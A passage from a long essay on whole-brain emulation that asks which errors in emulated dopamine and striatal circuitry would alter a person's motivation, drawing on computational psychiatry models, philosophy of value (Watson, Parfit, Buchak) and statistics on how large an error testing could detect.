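Here c is the strength of the motion, μ is how much it counts, σ dW is random noise, and λ determines what happens to evidence already collected. If λ is zero, all the evidence counts equally. Early evidence grows if λ is positive, as in the impulsive circuit, and leaks away if λ is negative, as in the indecisive one. With no limit, evidence from the start of a two-second display counts about seven times as much as evidence from the end if λ is 1 per second, and about a seventh as much if λ is −1.

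This is close to what an engineer would need, because it traces a small change in a particular receptor to a parameter that can be estimated from behaviour. It also suggests that an error of 2 or 3 per cent can matter if nothing compensates for it. But the circuit's task is to judge moving dots, not to pursue rewards, and the researchers altered NMDA receptors rather than dopamine. Estimating λ from choices could also take a very long time. The shorter of the two designs they simulated had 33,000 trials, although they had not tried to make it efficient.

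The balance of excitation and inhibition may also be too simple a summary of circuit changes. *Beyond excitation/inhibition imbalance in multidimensional models of neural circuit changes* tests this summary with a detailed model of mouse sensory cortex, and warns that the net effect of changing any one circuit property is extremely difficult to predict.

### One parameter with several possible causes

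In *Computational Psychiatry of ADHD*, Hauser, Fiore and colleagues (2016) worked in the opposite direction, from a behavioural parameter to its possible causes. People with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) respond inconsistently on many tasks. Hauser and colleagues had earlier found that adolescents with ADHD chose more randomly than others. In the fitted model, this difference corresponded to a lower inverse temperature rather than impaired learning.

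They propose that the cause is low neural gain, which is how strongly a neuron amplifies the difference between strong and weak inputs. With low gain, the brain represents two options almost alike, so small fluctuations can switch it from one to the other. In their simulations of an attention test, lowering the inverse temperature made the model miss targets and respond to the wrong items, two errors common in ADHD.

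But their circuit models suggest that low gain could come from reduced dopamine release in the striatum or from a fault in either D1 or D2 receptors. Other models produce the same variability by reducing noradrenaline in the frontal cortex. Methylphenidate, a common treatment for ADHD, slows dopamine uptake, and in the toy model a 20 per cent cut in uptake would compensate equally well for low release or low receptor sensitivity. The drug's success therefore does not show which explanation is correct. Hauser and colleagues expect different faults to produce different subgroups of patients, but say researchers need better tasks to tell them apart.

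### Building the striatum from its parts

Another approach models the cells first and the behaviour later. In *The microcircuits of striatum in silico*, Hjorth, Kozlov and colleagues (2020) set out to reconstruct the mouse striatum at full scale from the known shapes, electrical properties and connections of its neurons. About 95 per cent of these are projection neurons, including the Go and NoGo neurons. The rest are interneurons, which act within the striatum.

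The detail makes such a model slow to run. *A Spiking Neural Network Builder for Systematic Data-to-Model Workflow* describes a simplified version in which each neuron is a single point. This version represents a cubic millimetre of tissue with 38,237 Go neurons, the same number of NoGo neurons and 2,577 interneurons. To find such a model's learning rate, researchers would have to add rules for how its synapses change, connect it to a task and fit the learning model to its choices.

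Detailed models can also reveal physical settings that the behavioural models leave out. *Multiscale simulations* describes Lindroos and colleagues' (2018) model of a striatal projection neuron, which includes the chemical signals inside the cell. Dopamine usually acts by modifying ion channels, but it can influence movement within a couple of hundred milliseconds. The model suggested that dopamine fibres excite striatal neurons directly, and experiments then found that the fibres release glutamate, a fast excitatory transmitter, along with dopamine. An engineer who corrected an emulation's dopamine release but not its glutamate release could therefore get the timing of its responses wrong.

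### Working backwards from data

Researchers with a detailed model can search for all the physical settings that fit a set of observations. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this, based on an existing approach called simulation-based inference. Researchers run the model many times with different settings and train an artificial neural network on the results. Given a real recording, the network estimates how probable each combination of settings is.

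They tested the method on a crab version of the stomach circuit, with 31 settings and 18 measures of its rhythm. As in the earlier lobster study, very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm, but the circuit rarely worked when the researchers chose each setting independently. The method also found a continuous path between two successful combinations of settings. The rhythm stayed almost constant along this path, but moving off it in a stiff direction soon destroyed the rhythm.

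Extra measurements helped, though not equally for every setting. In a model of a single neuron, fitting only the number of spikes reproduced that number but not the spikes' timing. Adding six measures of the neuron's voltage narrowed the range of possible settings. The fit then estimated the potassium conductance quite well, but the speed at which the neuron adapts remained poorly known. *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles* applies the same method to recordings of human motor neurons, and some of its estimates also remained broad.

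In principle, an engineer could use this method to estimate probable values for dopamine release, receptor sensitivity and uptake from a person's choices and brain recordings. If several combinations of values fitted the data, the method would at least show that more than one was possible. Its estimates would still be misleading if the emulation left out something important, such as the release of glutamate by dopamine fibres.

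It would also take an enormous amount of computing. Gonçalves and colleagues ran a million simulations for one type of ion channel. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers at Fudan University have simulated a highly simplified brain with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. At that speed, five minutes of brain activity would take ten hours to simulate, and a million such runs, one after another, would take more than 1,100 years. Researchers would have to use far fewer runs or fit smaller circuits separately. Even small circuits are not easy to fit. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* (Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues, 2025) still describes detailed models of ion channels as difficult to fit to recordings.

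### Where brain emulation stands

In their 2025 review of the field, Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation. Most wiring maps lack the molecular detail needed to work out how strongly neurons affect one another, and data on both the wiring and the activity of the same brain are extremely rare. Recordings of neuromodulators are also sparse. The reviewers think it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

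They add that researchers often cannot determine a model's parameters from passive recordings, which are made without disturbing the brain. In the toy model, a researcher who recorded the steady effect and the length of each pulse could work out the uptake speed and the product of release and receptor sensitivity. More recordings of those two outcomes would not separate release from receptor sensitivity. But a known dose of a drug that activates the receptors directly would reveal their sensitivity, because its effect does not depend on dopamine release.

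The most complete attempts at emulation so far involve fruit flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and that the emulation had produced several behaviours there. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The brain model is published and builds on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues described in 2024, but Eon had not released the code that connects it to the body.

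In the 2024 model, each neuron's firing depends on its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether they excite or inhibit. According to Asimov Press, this was enough to reproduce activity related to feeding and grooming. But these factors do not include neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond and learn. Unless someone changed the settings by hand, the model would react to sugar the same way whether the fly was starving or had just eaten. Eon may have added something to represent such states, but a working body is not evidence that it did.

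*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by HHMI Janelia, Google and other partners. Once researchers have identified the dopamine neurons, a wiring map can show where their fibres go, but not how much dopamine they release or how other neurons respond to it. The map is also not a running model, so it does not simulate motivation, correctly or incorrectly.

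Flies could still help close the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting detailed data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same small animals, then testing which details an emulation needs. For example, researchers could silence the dopamine neurons in a real fly and in its emulation, and check whether both lose interest in the same things.

### What dead tissue could show

Current methods for mapping every synapse destroy the brain, so researchers use them only after death. The usual method, electron microscopy, shows the shapes of neurons and synapses clearly but reveals little about receptor types or ion channels. Expansion microscopy makes preserved tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope can show its details. It can keep labels attached to particular molecules, so it could show where dopamine receptors and transporters are, as well as which neurons connect.

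The table compares what such methods might show about each physical cause of the learning rate with what would probably remain unknown.

| Setting | What preserved tissue might show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | A direct count | Which synapses change together when the person learns |
| Receptor density | The number and location of labelled receptors | How strongly each receptor affects its neuron |
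| Uptake speed | The number and location of labelled transporters | How fast each transporter works |
| Dopamine release | The position of dopamine fibres | How much dopamine a burst releases |
| Time window | Some of the molecules involved | How fast their reactions run |

Dopamine levels are even harder to determine than receptor densities. The concentration between neurons depends on continuous release and uptake, and it can rise and fall within a second. Even if a method preserved every dopamine molecule in place, it would capture only one moment, and dying might have changed the concentration. The engineer needs to know how dopamine responds to good and bad surprises, which can't be determined from a single moment.

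The remaining errors would add up. If each of the five settings in the toy model were typically wrong by 20 per cent, and the errors were independent, the learning rate would typically be wrong by about 37 per cent. An engineer could adjust the emulation until its learning rate matched the person's, but only if someone had measured the person's rate while they were alive. Even then, many different adjustments would produce a match.

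Brain scans of living people can already estimate dopamine receptor levels and dopamine release, though only as averages over a region. Combining these estimates with recordings of how the person's brain and choices respond to a dopamine drug could rule out many wrong settings. Researchers would have to collect those data before death, because preserved tissue cannot respond to a drug.

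## Whether these parameters are values or capacities

Even with all these measurements, an engineer would probably have to leave some errors uncorrected, and would need to know which ones mattered most. An emulation that takes twice as long to learn a language has lost some ability but may still want everything the original person wanted. If it no longer cares how its daughter is doing, it has changed more seriously, even if it learns just as fast as the original did.

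Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as a friend's happiness or playing music well. A capacity is how well the person learns about the things they care about and gets them. A temperament is a lasting style that affects how the person pursues anything. It is neither a value nor a capacity, because a cautious person and a bold one may care about the same things and be equally good at getting them, yet go about it differently.

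A fitted parameter could be any of the three. We can classify it by asking whether it has a correct setting, whether the person endorses it on reflection, or whether it appears across many situations.

### Correctness

Under the correctness test, a parameter that has a best setting for the environment should be a capacity. The test's premises are that a capacity can be set well or badly for a given environment because it serves a person's aims, and that, because values supply those aims, facts about the environment cannot show that a value is set wrongly.

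The learning rate passes this test easily. Suppose a button's average payout drifts slightly at random after each press, and each payout also varies around that average by luck. Let q be the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the luck. In the long run, the learning rate that keeps the stored value closest to the true average is

α = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2

If the variance from luck is 100 times the variance of the average's drift (q = 0.01), the best learning rate is about 0.10. If the two variances are equal, it is 0.62. This formula comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy observations. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that when the speed of change itself varies, the best learning rate should rise and fall with it.

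Timothy Behrens and colleagues reported in 2007 that people learn faster when the odds are changing. In an experiment described in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 when nothing changed, 0.55 when changes were rare and 0.75 when they were frequent. But people are far from perfect at this. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports that they adjusted to changing odds but not, overall, to the amount of luck. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding* calls the evidence equivocal, since some experiments found slower learning when the odds changed more. This does not affect the argument, which requires only that a best setting exists, not that people find it.

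A more serious objection is that the best setting can depend on what the person cares about. The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. Someone who gathers wild mushrooms would much rather miss a good meal than eat a poisonous one, so they should learn more from bad outcomes than from good ones. The environment can also make unequal learning correct. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, people learned faster from wins when the pattern of wins kept changing, and faster from losses when the pattern of losses kept changing, because those outcomes carried more information.

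The premise that values have no correct setting is also open to dispute. Some philosophers believe that values can be mistaken, and that someone who enjoys cruelty for its own sake has got something wrong. If they are right, a parameter could have a correct setting and still be a value. A liking for sugar helped people's ancestors survive, but that doesn't show it has a best setting if "best" means best for the person's own aims.

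### Endorsement

People sometimes want things they do not value. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to do this even though he sees nothing good in it, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh.

The strength of a desire therefore does not show how much a person values its object. Watson suggests that people's values are the principles and aims they would describe "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life. On this view, changing a parameter changes someone's values only if it changes what they would say in such a moment.

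Watson was partly responding to Harry Frankfurt, who had argued in 1971 that people identify with a desire when they want it to be the one that moves them to act. On Frankfurt's account, a smoker who wants to be free of his craving identifies with his wish to quit. Watson objects that wanting to be free of the craving is just another desire, and asks why it should represent the smoker any more than the craving does. Adding a further desire to be moved by that one repeats the problem. In his view, people usually ask first what is worth doing, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. Someone checking an emulation of the smoker should therefore ask whether it thinks smoking is worthwhile as well as whether it would like to keep the craving.

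The answers may be hard to interpret. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have a clear idea of the good life. Upbringing can also leave someone with attitudes that only sound like values. A man may feel that divorce is wicked but, when he thinks about it, see no reason to stay married.

Some values also depend on appetites that nobody chose. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and that many would feel a loss if tasteless capsules fed them and removed their hunger. An emulation does not need food, so an engineer might see no reason to reproduce the original person's appetite. But if that person valued long dinners with friends, the emulation might not value them without hunger.

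The endorsement test cannot classify every parameter directly, because hardly anyone has an opinion about their own learning rate, though people do have opinions about being patient or bold and about what they do as a result.

### Generality

A value should show up in more than one setting. If a woman cares about honesty, she will probably be honest at work as well as at home. Researchers have compared only a few fitted parameters across games, and a person's estimate in one game only weakly predicts their estimate for the same parameter in another.

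Risk-taking is a good case for this test because researchers have measured it in many ways. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) used 39 measures, including gambling tasks, questions about how often people did risky things, and questions about how willing they were to take risks. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the measures correlated only weakly, with average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 within each of these three classes and 0.03 to 0.13 across them.

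Even so, the researchers found a general factor, a tendency to take risks that contributes a little to many of the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variation the statistical model explained and had a test-retest reliability of 0.85 over six months. The low correlations do not rule this out. If every pair of 39 measures correlated at only 0.10, their average would still have a reliability of about 0.81, because what the measures share adds up while what is specific to each tends to cancel out.

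A single game reveals little about such a factor. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, found that people's answers to questions about risk were fairly stable over time, while their behaviour in tasks was considerably less stable. An emulation that gambled exactly as the original person did in one task might still drive much more recklessly than that person.

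A trait can affect almost everything a person does without being a value. Intelligence does, and it is a capacity. Many values have a narrow object. A father's love for his son may not affect how he treats other children, but it will affect how he treats his son whether the boy is ill, in trouble or playing football. Varying the situation and the object separately can therefore help distinguish values from capacities. A concern that persists across situations but only for certain objects looks like a value, while a trait that also persists across objects is more likely to be a capacity or a temperament.

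### Whether impatience is a taste or a mistake

The discount factor, γ, is difficult to classify because philosophers disagree about whether it has a correct setting. Almost everyone accepts that an uncertain reward is worth less than a certain one. The dispute is about pure time preference, caring less about a pleasure or pain only because it is later. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, warns that researchers often fail to separate pure time preference from discounting for uncertainty. A fitted γ usually reflects both. In the experiment with the changing learning rates, people who discounted more for uncertainty also tended to discount delayed money more steeply outside the task, although the correlation of 0.49 came from only 17 people.

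If an emulation discounted the future because it wrongly believed that promised rewards would never arrive, correcting that belief would repair a capacity. Pure time preference is the discounting that would remain if all such beliefs were correct.

In a passage quoted in *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, Henry Sidgwick wrote that whether a moment comes earlier or later is not in itself a reasonable ground for caring more about it. John Rawls disagreed with Sidgwick about a great deal, but *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* points out that he explicitly agreed with him about this. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes another argument for the same view, that impatient people can expect less pleasure overall, by their own standards.

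Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, tests this view on an imaginary man called Proximus, who often puts off a mild pain even though he knows it will be much worse later. Proximus understands the facts and does not regret being this way. Parfit thinks the best objection to him is that a pain is no less painful because it comes later. But people who give priority to their own interests cannot use this objection, because a pain is also no less painful when someone else feels it. Proximus can ask why he should not be allowed to care about when a pain occurs if they are allowed to care about who feels it.

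Parfit also asks you to imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. A nurse explains that you either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, and few would consider this irrational, so it is hard to maintain that the timing of a pain can never matter. Yet the preference doesn't extend to other people's pain. Parfit would be greatly distressed to learn that his mother had suffered for months before she died, even though her suffering was over. He thinks caring less about the further future may be irrational, but that we cannot be sure while we are undecided about the reason.

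Podgorski imagines a man called Garfield who minds pain more on Mondays. This seems absurd, and the obvious explanation is that the day of the week is an arbitrary reason for a preference. Followers of David Hume reply that basic preferences need no reasons as long as they are consistent with one another. The argument is still unsettled, and Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides.

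An engineer could copy γ without settling the dispute. Even if Proximus is irrational, an emulation of him should be irrational in the same way, and raising its γ to 1 would make it more prudent but less like him. The dispute matters more when someone has to decide how bad an error in γ would be. The endorsement test can help here, because the same parameter can be a weakness in one person and part of a temperament that another is content with. Hume wrote that he might very much regret his weakness for nearer pleasures, while Proximus has no such regrets. If an error made each man's emulation more patient, Hume's would find it easier to do what Hume already thought best, while Proximus's would act against preferences he stood by.

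### Where an attitude to risk belongs

According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, a person should multiply the utility of each outcome (how much they value it) by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. The theory attributes caution about money to how much a person values the outcomes. Someone might prefer a certain £50 to a coin flip for £100 because the second £50 would matter less to them than the first.

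Buchak (2017) argues in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* that attitude to risk is a separate part of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. In her example, someone can take a dull but stable job, worth 4 units of utility, or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing (worth 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7).

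Buchak treats the start-up as a guaranteed 1 unit plus a series of possible improvements, such as an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 units more. Expected utility theory weights each improvement by its probability, p. In Buchak's theory, people may instead weight it by a risk function, r(p), such as p² for a cautious person or √p for a bold one.

| Improvement | Probability | Weight for a cautious person | Weight for a bold person |
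|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 more | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 1 more | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| **Value of the start-up** | **4.01** | **3.10** | **4.88** |

A cautious person takes a stable job and a bold one joins a start-up, though they agree on how good and how likely each outcome is. Buchak argues that neither is mistaken. If she is right, an attitude to risk fits best as a temperament, since it is neither a capacity nor a difference in how much people value the outcomes.

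An opponent could reply that the example leaves out something the cautious person cares about. Failing after giving up a safe job might bring regret, which would make failure worth less than 1 unit. The attitude to risk would then be part of the utilities. Buchak argues that her theory is not just expected utility with more complicated outcomes. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that utilities that depend only on wealth cannot fully explain plausible levels of caution. A utility function curved enough to explain why people refuse small bets would also predict absurd caution about large ones.

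Armendt also discusses whether one risk function applies to all of a person's choices. The weak correlations between the 39 measures are a reason to doubt this, since the same person may be cautious with money but take risks when climbing a mountain. But the general factor suggests that people's attitudes to risk are at least partly consistent.

In the model by Möller and Bogacz, dopamine gain is more like Buchak's risk function than a utility. It changes how attractive a spread of possible outcomes is, whatever the prize. An emulation with too high a gain could therefore rank every certain outcome as the original person did and still leave a stable job that the person would have kept. An error in temperament alone could change a life as much as a new value would.

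### Patience, risk and cognitive ability

In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) found that German adults with lower cognitive ability tended to be more impatient and more averse to risk. Their representative sample of about 1,000 people took two tests of cognitive ability and made choices with real money, which measured their risk aversion and their impatience over a one-year horizon. If patience were purely a taste, there would be no obvious reason for it to correlate with cognitive ability.

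This could mean that some impatience is a failure to work out what waiting is worth, which would make γ partly a capacity. But people with lower scores may have had less reason to trust that a promised payment would arrive, or more need for the money now. A correlation with ability also does not show that something is a capacity, since liking chess is a taste even though people who are good at chess tend to like it more.

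Careless choices could also produce part of the link. Suppose a careful person faces 20 choices between money now and more money later, and prefers to wait in 15 of them. Someone with the same preferences who answers 40 per cent of the questions at random will wait in 13 on average, because random answers pull the total towards 10. If the careful person took the money now in most of the choices, the same carelessness would look like patience. A researcher could check this by giving everyone both kinds of list. If people with lower ability seemed impatient on one and patient on the other, they would differ from other people mainly in their inverse temperature.

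### Patients who disown or endorse a change

The tests are harder to apply to people whose motivation changes during treatment. For example, a man with Parkinson's disease who has never been interested in gambling might start taking a dopamine agonist and lose his savings on slot machines. After his doctor stops the drug, he might say that the gambling was never what he wanted.

The teacher rejected gambling before he took the drug and rejects it now, so by the endorsement test the drug seems to have changed his motivation and not his values. He might have defended the gambling while he was taking the drug, though. Watson recognises that drugs can temporarily colour a person's judgements of what is worthwhile, which he says makes their values harder to identify. The teacher's judgements before and after are better evidence than any he made on the drug, because they are stable and he had time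 to reflect. They are still imperfect evidence, since losing his savings gives him a strong motive to disown the gambling, and someone who had won a fortune might judge it differently.

A hypothetical woman with the same disease has deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver small electrical pulses. She used to be shy and careful. With the stimulator on, she makes new friends and plans to travel alone. She says she has finally become the person she always wanted to be, but her husband says he no longer recognises her.

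She endorses the change, but with a brain that the stimulation has altered. Her doctors could ask her again with the stimulator off. If she still wanted the new life, the stimulation would probably have helped her to act on values she already had. If she wanted it only while the stimulator was on, the stimulation might have changed her values or only biased her judgement. We can't tell which from Watson's account, because neither state is obviously the cool moment. Her answers from before the operation would show whether she had changed, but not whether she was wrong to change.

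An emulation with faulty settings is in a similar position to this woman, except that there may be no way to switch the fault off. If its values had changed, it might sincerely approve of the new ones, so asking whether it is happy with what it wants would not be enough. Someone would have to compare its answers with those the original person gave while alive, and allow for how people's values ordinarily change over time.

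Apathy creates the opposite difficulty. A man with apathy may say, as he always has, that his grandchildren and his garden matter most to him, yet not have phoned the children or picked up a spade for months. Judged by his words alone, his values are intact. But Watson argues that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that they did not hold it.

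It therefore matters how the man behaves when acting is easy. If he is delighted when the grandchildren visit and will weed a flower bed when someone hands him a trowel, he still values these things but has trouble getting started. This would fit a low acceptance bias, since someone with a low bias may still accept offers of a large reward for little effort. If he were indifferent even with the grandchildren in the room, it would be much less plausible that he cared about them for their own sake. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and a gradual fall in motivation could take him from one to the other without changing what he says.

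### How a learning error can change what someone likes

An error in a capacity may become an error in values, because people learn many of their likings. Suppose the original person belongs to a choir and enjoys half of the rehearsals, which are worth 1 point each, while the other half are worth nothing. By the formula used earlier for depression, the stored value of going settles at 0.50 for someone who learns equally from good and bad surprises, and at 0.33 for someone who learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones.

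Suppose that an emulation starts with a perfect copy of the stored value, 0.50, but has a learning rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, while the original person's rates were both 0.1. The table shows their average stored values if both keep attending. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Rehearsals attended | Original person | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
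| 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

If a quiet evening at home is reliably worth 0.41, the original person prefers the choir. The emulation does too at first, but by about the sixth rehearsal it would rather stay home, so the two have learned different preferences from the same evenings. If the emulation then stops going, correcting its learning rates will not restore the old preference, for the same reason that restoring dopamine may not end apathy.

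Perhaps only a belief has changed. The emulation may care about music and company as much as the original person did, but underestimate how much of either the choir would provide. Showing it a record of how the rehearsals went could test this. If it said that it had been too pessimistic and went back to the choir, the error would have affected only a capacity.

But the emulation might accept the record and still not want to return. After a year at home, it could have lost touch with the other singers and come to care more about its books. If it still preferred this on calm reflection, and spent its time accordingly, it would have different values from the original person. They would still count as values even though they came from a faulty learning rate, because everyone's values come partly from how they happened to learn.

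## Which emulation errors would change what a person wants

An engineer who could repair only some of an emulation's errors would want to start with those that affect its motivation most. The psychiatric models suggest which errors might affect motivation, but they cannot rank them by the size of that effect, because nobody has measured how far a given physical error would shift any of the models' parameters in a human brain.

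### A map of likely errors

Errors in dopamine gain and errors in the balance between the Go and NoGo pathways have similar effects on choice, but they arise in different places. In the table, a balance error means one pathway is too strong even when dopamine is normal, for example because the emulation has too few receptors of one type.

| Error | Likely change in behaviour | Similar condition in people | Value, temperament or capacity | Evidence |
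|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine gain too high | Gambles more and works harder for rewards | Gambling on dopamine agonists | Temperament | Moderate, but researchers dispute which parameter changes |
| Dopamine gain too low | Turns down rewards that take hard work | Parkinson's disease without medication; can look like apathy | Temperament | Moderate, with the same dispute |
| NoGo pathway too weak | Gives too little weight to costs and past losses | Compulsive gambling | Temperament | Moderate in animals, weak in people |
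| Learning too little from gains or too much from losses | Normal at first, then increasingly avoids uncertain rewards | Depression | Capacity, but can change values | Weak; patients differ only slightly from other people |
| Dopamine uptake too slow | Persists longer with a reward and may choose less consistently | No close match | Mainly capacity | Good in mice, weak in people |
| Serotonin signalling too weak | Less willing to wait, and learns less from punishment | Impulsivity | Disputed | Modest average effects with wide uncertainty |
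| Model-based weight too low | Keeps pursuing outcomes it no longer wants | Compulsion | Capacity | Fairly consistent but weak link with compulsion |

None of these parameters specifies what a person cares about, but the learning error seems the most likely to eventually change their values, as in the choir example.

A table makes the likely behaviour look more certain than it is. According to the review *Putting desire on a budget*, animals generally work harder for rewards when they have more dopamine. But dopamine may also affect how closely choices follow past rewards. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* (Beeler, 2012) reviews an experiment in which mice chose between two levers whose relative value kept changing. Mice with raised background dopamine based their choices less on past rewards, which corresponds to a lower inverse temperature. Beeler suggests that an animal with plenty of dopamine can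 spare the energy to explore, while one with little dopamine has to stick to what has been rewarded before.

However, *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats* reports that rats also chose more randomly when a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, although they learned as well as before. If both results apply to people, erratic choices could result from either too much dopamine or too little, as poor performance can.

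Receptor errors are just as hard to infer from behaviour. *Distinct roles for primate caudate dopamine D1 and D2 receptors* describes an experiment that reduced the number of D1 or D2 receptors in part of the marmoset striatum. Monkeys with fewer D1 receptors learned to tell images apart as well as normal monkeys did, which is surprising if D1 receptors help the Go pathway learn from rewards. Monkeys with fewer D2 receptors performed much more variably.

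A receptor error could also look like a learning error. *Computational psychopharmacology* describes a study of sulpiride, a drug that blocks D2 receptors. The drug changed volunteers' inverse temperature (how closely their choices followed the values they had learned) when they were choosing between possible gains, but not when they were trying to avoid losses. It did not change their learning rate. An emulation with a similar fault might learn normally from gains but choose as if it had learned badly.

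The clearest evidence on slow uptake comes from mice with no dopamine transporter. Rossi and Yin (2015), in *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning*, found that these mice licked for a reward in longer bouts than normal mice but gave up sooner once the reward stopped coming. A simple increase in wanting does not explain both changes. The result is also hard to apply to an emulation. Tilley, Cagniard and colleagues (2007), in *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression*, point out that slow uptake raises the background level of dopamine, which might cause the brain to adapt. The mice had their whole lives to adapt, whereas an emulation would start with an adult brain adapted to normal uptake.

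Across drug studies in people, Mkrtchian and colleagues found no clear effect of dopamine or serotonin on a category that combined model-based control with flexible learning, so an engineer who measured a low model-based weight would not know which chemical to check. An increase in risk-taking with dopamine appeared only after they excluded outliers. Most of the serotonin studies used tryptophan depletion, which lowers serotonin for a few hours, in healthy people, so their results are weak evidence about the effects of a permanent shortage.

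### Shared and scattered errors

The human brain has about 400,000 dopamine neurons, according to BioNumbers' *Number of dopamine neurons on either side of brain*. Suppose that an emulation gets each neuron's dopamine release wrong by 20 per cent on average, with some neurons too high and others too low. If the errors are independent and behaviour depends only on the average release, most of them cancel. The typical error in the average is

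20% / √400,000 ≈ 0.03%

Suppose an engineer emulates every neuron accurately but sets one number, how strongly dopamine activates its receptors, 20 per cent too low. Dopamine's effect is then 20 per cent too low everywhere, so the errors don't cancel out across neurons.

Even a slight tendency for errors to go in the same direction matters. If c is the correlation between the errors of any two neurons, n is the number of neurons and σ is the typical error in one neuron, the typical error in the average is

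σ√[c + (1 − c)/n]

If the 20 per cent errors in individual neurons have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the average is off by about 2 per cent, more than 60 times as much as if the errors were independent. Adding more neurons would hardly reduce this error.

Shared errors are easy to introduce, for example by using one estimate for all cells of a type. The simulation itself can also cause them. Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons can fire in an artificial synchrony that disappears as the steps get shorter. Repeating a test with shorter steps would be a fairly simple way to check for this synchrony.

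Scattered errors can still do harm. A missing synapse might have helped store a particular memory, and other synapses might not make up for it. Some errors also fail to cancel out because an error in one direction has a larger effect than an equal error in the other. In the toy model of dopamine, uptake that is 20 per cent too slow raises the steady effect by 25 per cent, but uptake that is 20 per cent too fast lowers it by only 17 per cent. If dopamine stays near the neuron that releases it, scattered errors of this size would raise the average effect by about 4 per cent, regardless of the number of neurons.

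Averaging also assumes that the neurons do much the same job, which the distributional account of depression disputes.

### How large an error testing could detect

Engineers might avoid relying on the map by testing the person before the scan and the emulation afterwards. Both scores will contain noise, so a difference between them does not prove that the emulation is wrong. The smallest shift that would stand out is

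limit = 1.96 × √[(1 − R)(1/k + 1/m)]

Here R is the test's reliability, k is the number of times the person takes it and m is the number of times the emulation does. The limit is measured in standard deviations of people's scores on a single test. A fraction 1 − R of the variance in those scores is noise, and averaging the scores from repeated tests reduces that noise. With the factor 1.96, a perfect emulation would fail by chance 5 per cent of the time.

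The table assumes a reliability of 0.6.

| Tests of the person before the scan | Limit if the emulation takes one test | Limit if it takes very many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.39 |

If the person and the emulation are each tested once, only a shift of at least 1.75 standard deviations would stand out, which is enough to move an average person to about the 96th percentile. Testing the emulation repeatedly lowers this limit to 1.24 standard deviations, but the noise in the person's single score remains. If the scan destroyed the brain, the person can't be retested to reduce that noise, so extra tests before the scan are especially valuable.

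For comparison, several groups of patients with compulsive disorders had a model-based weight 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations below that of healthy people. To bring the detection limit below 0.5 standard deviations, the person would have to take the test seven times, even if the emulation took it as often as necessary. An error exactly at the limit would still be missed half the time. If the person and the emulation each took the test once, an error would have to be about 2.5 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being caught.

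These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that practice does not change the scores, that noise is independent between tests and follows a bell curve, and that the emulation's scores are as noisy as the person's. The reliability of 0.6 is also optimistic for a single session. Pike and colleagues found an average of 0.43 when they fitted sessions separately, and using that value raises the limits in the first row to 2.09 and 1.48.

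If the engineer repeated the emulation's test by restoring the same saved copy, each run would start in the same mood, so averaging the runs would not remove the mood's effect. The engineer would need to test the emulation on different days, as with the person, and either account for the effects of practice or erase its memory of the earlier tests.

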